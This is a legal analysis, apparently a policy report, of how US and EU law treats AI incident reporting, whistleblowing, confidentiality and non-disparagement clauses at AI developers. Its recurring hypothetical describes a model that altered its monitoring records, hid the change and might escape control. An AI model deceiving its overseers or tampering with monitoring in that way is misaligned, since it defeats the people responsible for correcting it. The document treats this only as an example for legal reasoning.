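| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
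| *Zauderer*, for some compelled commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could require such advertisements to disclose those costs. Judges disagree about how far the ruling applies beyond misleading advertisements.

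In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The majority said that abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic. Companies have since argued, sometimes successfully, that many other subjects are controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a warning about mobile-phone radiation in 2019. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and scientists disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

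Step 3 draws on two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports would have required companies to take positions on controversial political questions, but it suggested that the state could still make them disclose their existing policies. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a duty to assess how online services might harm children because the assessments required businesses to give opinions. Those assessments would have gone to the Attorney General on request and been exempt from public disclosure, so a court can block a reporting duty even when the reports are confidential.

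*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a November 2026 ruling on climate reports, distinguishes facts from opinions most clearly. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court allowed California to require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, because it considered these commercial facts useful to investors. It held that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, because that information was about other parties' conduct. It also rejected mandatory reports on climate-related financial risk, which called for predictions and value judgements on a contested subject.

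The ruling is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reporting requirement as well, reasoning that speech does not become commercial merely because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, even requirements to file factual reports would be at risk.

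### Challenges to AI disclosure laws in 2026

No company appears to have sued to block SB 53. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI challenged that law around the start of 2026. It argued that the law compelled speech and forced it to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

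In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people choose between AI models and so relate to "actual or potential" commercial transactions. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test because the law had so little to do with misleading advertisements. He decided that it was too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win.

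*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts say a broad ruling could undo similar laws across the country. The climate ruling makes that somewhat less likely for laws that require factual disclosures, because a three-judge panel normally has to follow the circuit's published decisions, but more likely for laws that demand opinions.

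xAI also sued Colorado in April over a law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing among other things that its disclosure rules compelled speech. The Justice Department joined that suit, but National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports that its own complaint relied on equal protection, not the First Amendment.

The federal government has raised the free-speech argument in an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 against state AI laws he considered onerous. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". A separate section sets up a Justice Department task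 force to sue states. That section lists interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations as grounds for suing, but includes free speech only by implication, in a reference to laws that are "otherwise unlawful".

SB 53 is an obvious candidate for Commerce's list, but *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported that the department missed its 11 March deadline. The list was still unpublished in June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted. The delay also holds up a possible federal replacement, because the order requires the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws within 90 days of the list's publication.

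An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one leaves courts to decide what violates the First Amendment. If the administration attacked SB 53's incident reports as compelled speech, it would also have to explain why the White House demanded incident disclosures in October.

### Facts, risk opinions and reports on colleagues

SB 53's incident reports probably fall on the safer side of the Ninth Circuit's line because they state past facts about the company's own product. A report that a model altered its monitoring records on Tuesday is much like a report of how much gas a factory burned last year. The incident reports are also short and confidential.

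A challenger still has some good arguments. The company must explain why the incident qualifies, which for deception by a model means judging whether the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that sincerely sees no increase can decline to report, but risks a penalty if the Attorney General disagrees. A report about what agents took from another company's servers might also resemble the reports on suppliers' emissions that California could not demand.

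Confidentiality could also hurt the state's case. The climate figures counted as commercial speech because investors could use them, but neither investors nor customers can use an incident report that the government keeps confidential. California might do better to argue that filing facts with a regulator differs from spreading a message. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Sindel* (1995), when it held that requiring a lawyer to report large cash payments to the tax authorities did not unconstitutionally compel speech.

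A requirement that companies disclose their opinions about risk is much harder to defend. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and to provide the state with summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These look much like the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected. California could reply that it asks developers only to summarise assessments they have already made, which is closer to disclosing an existing policy. But the act also requires them to describe in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk, as the state defines it.

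If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that it had no less restrictive means. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. If an AI developer won on similar reasoning, the state might regulate its models instead of its reports.

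If a law required the researcher to report a colleague, the rules for commercial speech would not obviously apply, because she is not selling anything. A court that started from *Riley* would then apply strict scrutiny. Yet governments have long compelled individuals to give factual evidence about others. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that even journalists must answer a grand jury's questions about crimes they have witnessed. A law requiring her to tell a regulator that an engineer had switched off a safety monitor would probably survive. A law requiring her to say whether he was fit to work on dangerous systems would be easier to challenge, because it would compel an opinion.

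The First Amendment doesn't apply if a private employer creates the duty to report. Under the state-action rule, the company can order an employee to report a colleague and include her opinion of him, and can dismiss her if she refuses. A constitutional question would arise only if the government had forced the company to adopt the policy.

### Reports that incriminate the person who files them

Suppose the researcher set up the faulty monitor herself and could face criminal charges for her mistake. A legal duty to report might seem to take away her Fifth Amendment protection against being forced to be a witness against herself in a criminal case.

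The Supreme Court considered the conflict between reporting duties and the privilege against self-incrimination in *California v. Byers* (1971). California required drivers involved in accidents that damaged property to stop and leave their names and addresses. Prosecutors charged Byers with overtaking improperly and with failing to stop. He argued that stopping would have helped them prove the first charge. The Court ruled against him 5–4, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices reasoned that the law served to regulate traffic, applied to all drivers rather than a group suspected of crime, and demanded only neutral information. Justice Harlan, who cast the fifth vote, thought the state's need for the information outweighed a real risk of incrimination.

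Byers had to give only his name and address. An AI incident report that asked the researcher what she changed, when and why would be closer to a confession. The Court has also refused to enforce reporting duties aimed at people likely to be criminals, as in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), where registering for a gambling tax meant admitting to an illegal business. AI staff are not such a group, so a general duty to report that an incident had happened would probably survive, though a duty to give a full account of one's own part in it might not. Legislators could avoid most of the problem by barring prosecutors from using the report against its author. The California Supreme Court had tried to give drivers this protection, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its decision.

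SB 53 avoids conflict with the privilege against self-incrimination by placing its reporting duty on the developer, since companies do not have that privilege. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate her personally.

An employee's legal position in an internal investigation depends on whether her employer is public or private. If a public agency tells her to answer or lose her job, *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) stops prosecutors from using her answers against her. A private developer acting on its own can make the same threat, dismiss her if she stays silent, and pass her answers to the police.

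## What whistleblower and labour laws let staff say, and to whom

Whistleblower and labour statutes give private-sector employees some of the protection that the First Amendment does not. Whistleblower statutes set conditions on who makes a report, what it is about, who receives it and what the employee believes. If a report fails any of these conditions, the employer may be free to punish the employee for it, even if it is true. Labour law can protect criticism as well as reports, including in a newspaper, but generally only when employees act together over their own working conditions.

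### Whistleblower laws compared

| Law | Speaker | Subject | Recipient | Belief | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Violation of law | Government agency, superior, or colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Damages, injunction, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California Labor Code, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Covered employee of a frontier developer | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violation of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Much the same |
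| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employee, former employee or individual contractor | Violation of law, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 (a bill) | Current or former employee or contractor | Violation of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapse | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, superior, or colleague who can act | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
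| EU Whistleblower Directive | Worker, contractor, shareholder, job applicant or former worker | Breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employer, public authority and, under conditions, the public | Reasonable grounds | Set by national law |

Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of federal, state or local law, but not reports of dangers that break no law. California's Supreme Court reads it broadly. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bar owner fired a bartender for complaining to him about unpaid wages. The court held that her complaint counted as a disclosure even though he already knew about the problem. An AI researcher can therefore claim protection for telling her manager about an unlawful release, even if he already knows about it.

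SB 53 added section 1107.1 to fill part of that gap. A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. These summaries would make it hard for a manager to keep a warning from the board.

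An employee may use SB 53's reporting channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a sincere employee with weak evidence could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the section if the company identified and punished her. The company might well identify her, because few people will have seen the logs and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it to try.

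New York's section 740 has no 50-person threshold, and the Institute notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. An employee who wants to tell a public body must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first. She may skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably believes the company would destroy evidence. California lets employees go straight to the authorities.

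Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government beforehand. For protection in California, she would have had to show reasonable cause to believe either that the company was breaking the law or that the danger was catastrophic. New York's standard is much lower, but a break-in at a company that hosts software is not obviously a danger to health or safety. The federal bill would suit her case better because it also covers dangers to national security.

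### The federal bill and its prospects

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of an "AI violation", meaning either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means, so an engineer could report badly guarded model weights without showing that anyone had taken them.

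The bill covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version extended protection to contractors, but the original text already includes them.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could leave early reports unprotected. If a researcher reports altered monitoring records on the day she finds them, there may not yet be a failure to respond, because nobody has had time to act. An employer could argue that the bill protects her only once the company has left the problem unaddressed. A court might reject this, since she needs only a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred, but Congress could avoid the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

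Six senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate record shows it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In a letter, 22 groups asked that committee's chairman to back it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November.

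The defence bill offered the better chance of passing, but Congress had not settled its final text as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, senators will have to start again with a new bill.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, could also take away some of California's protection. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it displaced SB 53's duties, employees could no longer report breaches of them. Section 1102.5 would still protect reports of breaches of the federal duties that replaced them, but the protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law might disappear. Lau and colleagues note a Politico report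 that one of the bill's authors was rewriting it to override only less stringent state laws.

### Proving retaliation and recovering losses

Employers seldom admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so much depends on who has to prove what. SB 53 and section 1102.5 use the same two-step test. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must defend it with clear and convincing evidence. S. 1792 would adopt the same two steps from a federal law on aviation whistleblowers. New York's section 740 has no equivalent, and an employer there can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds.

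Section 1102.5 also contains a 90-day presumption of retaliation, which California added in 2024. If the researcher reports a legal violation on 1 March and the company dismisses her on 20 April for copying files to her laptop, a court would presume that the dismissal was retaliation. The company could rebut this, but would need convincing evidence, for instance that it had dismissed other people for the same thing. SB 53 did not add the presumption to section 1107.1, so a covered employee whose report fits both sections should rely on both.

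The presumption doesn't help an employee whose complaint falls outside the statute. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing would help her a great deal if she had reported what she reasonably believed was a breach of child-protection law, but not if she had argued only that the launch was unwise, because section 1102.5 doesn't protect that argument.

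A California employer that retaliates may also owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, July 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year. On those figures, the penalty is less than a week's pay. The employee's own lawsuit, in which she can claim her actual losses, might be a stronger deterrent.

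Those losses may be hard to calculate. Equity, meaning shares or rights to them, appears to make up 44–57% of an engineer's pay, according to the same figures. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but they want statutes to guarantee it. This matters especially for S. 1792, which doubles back pay without defining it. If back pay includes equity that would have vested, a company could owe a large sum.

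Compensation also arrives too late for many foreign staff. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for foreign engineers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. S. 1792 would require her to complain to the Labor Department first, and she could sue only after 180 days without a final decision. California's statutes let her ask a judge for a temporary order much sooner, if she can show reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. Ganz and Koch propose giving such workers temporary permission to stay.

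### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The Institute is less harsh, because SB 53 created new legal duties whose violation any employee can report. It still lists several gaps in the protection for reporting dangers:

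- Contractors have no protection, although frontier companies often use them to attack and evaluate their own models.
- A danger that could kill 49 people falls below the threshold if it would injure nobody else seriously and cause less than $1 billion in damage.
- The harm must come from a single incident, so hundreds of separate deaths caused by one model might not count.
- A cyberattack that a human directs falls outside the definition, whatever its scale.

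An employee also has to estimate the harm before she speaks. If she found that a model gave dangerous advice about pathogens, she would have to judge whether the resulting outbreak would harm at least 51 people. The Institute worries that such calculations will deter people from reporting. She can have reasonable cause without being right, but that may not reassure an anxious employee.

There is a reasonable case for limiting who may report dangers. The staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents are likely to judge the risk best, so their reports should be better informed, as the Institute acknowledges. An engineer from another team might see a frightening transcript without knowing that a colleague had spent two days provoking the model into producing it. If the Attorney General's staff received every alarming transcript, they might miss one that showed a real danger.

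This argument supports limiting who SB 53 protects, but not which dangers they can report, since a well-informed employee is just as well informed about a danger to 40 people. It also doesn't explain why the law excludes contractors, since a specialist hired to attack a model may understand its failures better than the permanent staff do. And the requirement of reasonable cause already removes protection from people who report a transcript without finding out what it was. New York relies on that requirement and doesn't limit who is protected, which seems the better design. Protecting only a small group also makes anonymous reports easier to trace.

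### Why these laws leave out newspapers and opinions

American whistleblower laws aim to get information to someone who can investigate it. An official can check a claim privately and drop it if it is wrong, but a newspaper cannot undo the damage a mistaken story has done to a company. An article explaining how an AI model escaped its controls might also help someone reproduce the escape.

Opinions get less protection for a similar reason. A court can decide whether an employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model altered its records, but it has no comparable way to decide whether she was right to call her employer careless. An investigator can also do little with the word "careless". The statute covers the facts she reports, not her opinions, but she doesn't lose protection for a factual report by adding an opinion to it.

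Courts take the lists of recipients literally. *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) concerned two auditors whom Boeing dismissed for telling a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report certain frauds to a federal agency, to Congress or to a superior. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because a newspaper was not on the list. S. 1792 has a very similar list, so courts would probably read it the same way.

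The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects some disclosures to the press by civil servants. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from certain flights despite a hijacking alert. Ganz and Koch therefore go too far when they decline to recommend protection for public disclosure in the United States because they consider it unprecedented there. But no general law gives private employees the same freedom, and Ganz and Koch may be right that asking for it would endanger a bill.

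The Institute doubts that officials can always act on the reports they receive, which weakens the case for sending reports only to them. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous model breaks no law, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A covered employee could do everything SB 53 allows, and the company could still release the model on schedule.

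### When European law protects going public

Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a person who goes public after reporting to the authorities, whether or not they told their employer first, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may do the same if reporting to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because officials are colluding with the company. A researcher who learns on Friday that her employer will release a dangerous model on Monday could reasonably argue that these rules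 let her call a newspaper that weekend.

Since August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines without a minimum number of deaths. An employee can therefore report a neglected risk as a breach without estimating whether it would kill 50 people. She must still tie her disclosure to a breach of EU law, so the directive does not protect her if she says only that the company is careless. If her employer dismisses her for reporting, it must prove that the dismissal was justified. National laws put the directive into effect, so penalties and compensation vary by country.

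In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to an AI model provider can report suspected breaches to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act as such, so it protected employees from retaliation only if their report fell under another subject it covered, such as product safety or data protection.

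A Californian can also use the tool, but she may not have legal protection at home for doing so. SB 53 lists federal authorities and the state Attorney General, but no foreign authorities. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a "government or law enforcement agency", but it is unclear whether that includes a European one.

British law is closer to the directive than to American law. The Employment Rights Act covers information about dangers to anyone's health or safety. It can also protect disclosures to the press under strict conditions, which are less strict for exceptionally serious failures. Google DeepMind's staff in London may therefore be able to tell a reporter something that a colleague in California could not.

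### Labour law and the right to criticise

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main protection for criticism by private-sector employees in the United States. Section 7 gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. They may use this right in public and to express opinions.

"Concerted" means roughly that the employee acts with colleagues, on their behalf, or to get them to act together. A researcher probably meets this test if she posts a statement that her team has agreed on or asks colleagues to join her in a complaint, but probably not if she posts on her own that her company is careless.

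The activity must also concern the employees' interests *as employees*. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board found that they were worried about the patients, not their own working conditions.

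The nursing-home ruling weakens the legal position of AI safety staff, because their concerns are mostly about danger to other people. They can strengthen their position by explaining how the danger affects their own work. Writing "This model could help terrorists" would resemble the nurses' call, but staff would be describing working conditions if they wrote "We have two days to test each model, we work through the night, and managers punish those who object". The second statement would still tell the public much the same thing about safety. The 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn" also concerned working conditions, because it asked for protection against retaliation, so it would have a good claim, at least for signatories who were still employees.

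Even a group with a genuine workplace grievance can lose protection by being disloyal to their employer. The rule comes from *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcaster involved. During a contract dispute, technicians at its television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the programmes but did not mention the dispute. The station dismissed ten technicians, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the leaflets disparaged the product with no visible connection to a labour issue.

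Courts disagree about how harshly workers may criticise their employer's product when the criticism is connected to a labour dispute. In *DirecTV v. NLRB* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington protected satellite-television installers who told a local news programme that a new pay scheme pushed them to mislead customers. A year later, in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB*, another federal appeals court refused to protect sandwich-chain workers who wanted paid sick leave and had put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. Sick leave was plainly a working condition, but the court thought the posters attacked the food too sharply.

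Employees of AI companies who say that overwork makes their company's models unsafe are making the same sort of claim as the sandwich makers. They would be wise to name the workplace problem first, keep to facts they can support and leave out trade secrets. They would be at greater risk if they warned customers to stop using the product.

The act also excludes some of the people who know most. Supervisors and independent contractors have no rights under section 7. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement, in the employer's interest, to assign or responsibly direct other people's work or to exercise certain other powers, so the head of a small safety team may qualify. The Supreme Court has also excluded "managerial" employees, who make company policy, so a senior researcher who writes the safety framework could lose protection even if nobody reports to her.

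An employee has six months to file a charge with the Board, and she cannot sue on her own if its general counsel declines to take up the case. The general counsel must prove that her protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal. The employer can then win by showing that it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway, while California's whistleblower laws require stronger proof from the employer. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but cannot fine the employer.

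Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees even when they act alone. It forbids employers to punish an employee for disclosing information about working conditions, though it doesn't allow her to reveal trade secrets. It would more clearly cover disclosing the two-day testing schedule than sharing her opinion of the model.

### One message, four recipients

Suppose the researcher writes this email: "Outside any test, our model altered its monitoring records and hid the change. I believe it could escape our control and cause mass deaths. Managers know this and plan to release it next week." She has reasonable cause to believe every sentence. The table shows whether each whistleblower law would protect her if she worked where it applied, assuming that she is a covered employee in California and that the release would breach the AI Act in Europe.

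| Recipient | California | New York | S. 1792, if enacted | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attorney general | Yes | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Yes | Yes, for the AI Office or a national authority |
| A private evaluator | No | No | No | Probably not |
| A newspaper | No | No | No | Yes, if Article 15's conditions are met |

It is lawful everywhere for an employee to report a safety concern to her manager, and doing so creates evidence that her employer knew about the report. If she writes only to the attorney general, the company may never learn her name. But if it dismisses her a month later, she will have to show that it knew or suspected she had made the report.

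A group such as METR could probably judge the evaluator's claim better than most government lawyers, yet none of the American laws lists such a group as a recipient. She would do better to write to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, which is surely a "federal authority" under SB 53 and a public body under New York law. S. 1792 less clearly covers the center, because it refers to regulatory and law enforcement agencies and the center is arguably neither.

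Ganz and Koch would protect evaluators who blow the whistle themselves, but do not add private evaluators to the list of outside recipients. Their initiative offers a partial substitute called Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An expert's answer could also help an employee show later that she had reasonable cause.

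If the American researcher sends the email to a newspaper, no whistleblower law in the table protects her. The National Labor Relations Act probably doesn't help either, since she wrote alone and about the public's safety. If she sent the same email to the Attorney General an hour earlier to protect herself, California law would forbid the company to dismiss her for that email, but not for the one to the newspaper. The company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the leak alone. A signed confidentiality agreement and a record of dismissing other leakers would be strong evidence of this.

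## Confidentiality, non-disparagement and reporting rules in contracts and company policies

Whistleblower statutes do not protect most public statements, but they do not forbid them either. An employee's contract often does forbid them, and it may also require her to tell her managers what she knows while keeping it from everyone else.

### How three ordinary clauses work together

Suppose the researcher who found the altered monitoring records has signed these three clauses. They are invented, but an employment lawyer would recognise the wording.

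1. *Reporting.* "The employee shall promptly report any suspected safety problem to her manager or to Compliance. Failure to do so may result in dismissal."
2. *Confidentiality.* "The employee shall not disclose non-public information about the company, its models or its business to any outsider, during or after her employment."
3. *Non-disparagement.* "The employee shall not make any statement, true or false, that could harm the reputation of the company or its products, during or after her employment."

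Suppose an employee of an AI developer finds company records of a safety incident, and her contract has reporting, confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. The reporting clause requires her to tell her manager about the records. The confidentiality clause bars her from telling a journalist or a private evaluator. The non-disparagement clause bars her from calling the company careless, even if she uses only facts from the newspapers. After she reports, only her managers decide whether the information goes any further.

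The table shows what changes if the company deletes one clause. It leaves out other law, such as an agent's general duty to inform her employer.

| Clauses she has signed | May she keep the problem to herself? | May she show the records to an outside evaluator? | May she publicly call the company careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | No | No | No |
| No reporting clause | Yes | No | No |
| No confidentiality clause | No | No, if they could harm the company's reputation | No |
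| No non-disparagement clause | No | No | Yes, without confidential facts |

If an employee's contract has both a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause, deleting only the confidentiality clause still leaves her unable to reveal that a model deceived its developer, because even a true account would harm the developer's reputation. If only the non-disparagement clause is deleted, she can tell a reporter that she thinks the company is careless, but the confidentiality clause still prevents her from giving her best evidence.

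A non-disparagement clause matters most after an employee leaves. While she works there, the company can often dismiss her for criticism even without such a clause. After she leaves, it needs a contract to keep her from criticizing it, and it has to offer or threaten something to get her to sign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

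Companies usually offer severance pay in exchange for confidentiality and non-disparagement promises, and an employee who declines the money loses nothing she already had. OpenAI, however, threatened in its documents to take away pay that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity at stake was at least 85% of his family's net worth. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026) reports that he apparently forfeited it, but OpenAI soon changed its position. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the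 power to take back vested equity, some signed by Altman.

Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Of the three clauses, it had deleted the third and kept the second. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosing something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

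OpenAI gave way after about a week of bad publicity, though no court had ruled against it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this kind of pressure works partly because the companies fear that staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make talented people harder to hire and keep. That seems right for companies competing for a small number of researchers, but the same pressure would do much less to protect a contractor whom the company can easily replace.

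### The right-to-warn letter

Hilton and Kokotajlo were among the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) on 4 June. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrated on illegal acts when many AI risks were still legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

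1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those three recipients, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
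4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they keep the freedom to go public.

All four principles bind the company. None of them would oblige an employee to report anything.

The third and fourth principles depend on a distinction between trade secrets and confidential information, which William Saunders, another signatory, draws in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He treats trade secrets as information about how internal systems work that would let another organisation copy them. Confidential information is broader and includes internal discussions, as well as details of safety systems that give the company no advantage over competitors. On this view, the altered monitoring records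 would be confidential, but the mere fact that a model altered them would hardly be a trade secret.

The fourth principle was the hardest for companies to accept because it would sometimes excuse a deliberate leak. It also has no test for when a process has failed. If the board has had the researcher's report for three weeks and is still discussing it, she and her employer could disagree in good faith about whether she may call a newspaper. The EU's directive handles this better because it gives authorities a deadline for their feedback.

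### Laws that override these clauses

American law overrides confidentiality clauses mainly so that employees can talk to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

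The SEC can penalize a company for a clause's wording even if nobody has obeyed it. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for telling witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no witness who had kept quiet as a result. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. The SEC's rule also applies to privately held companies, which include many AI developers.

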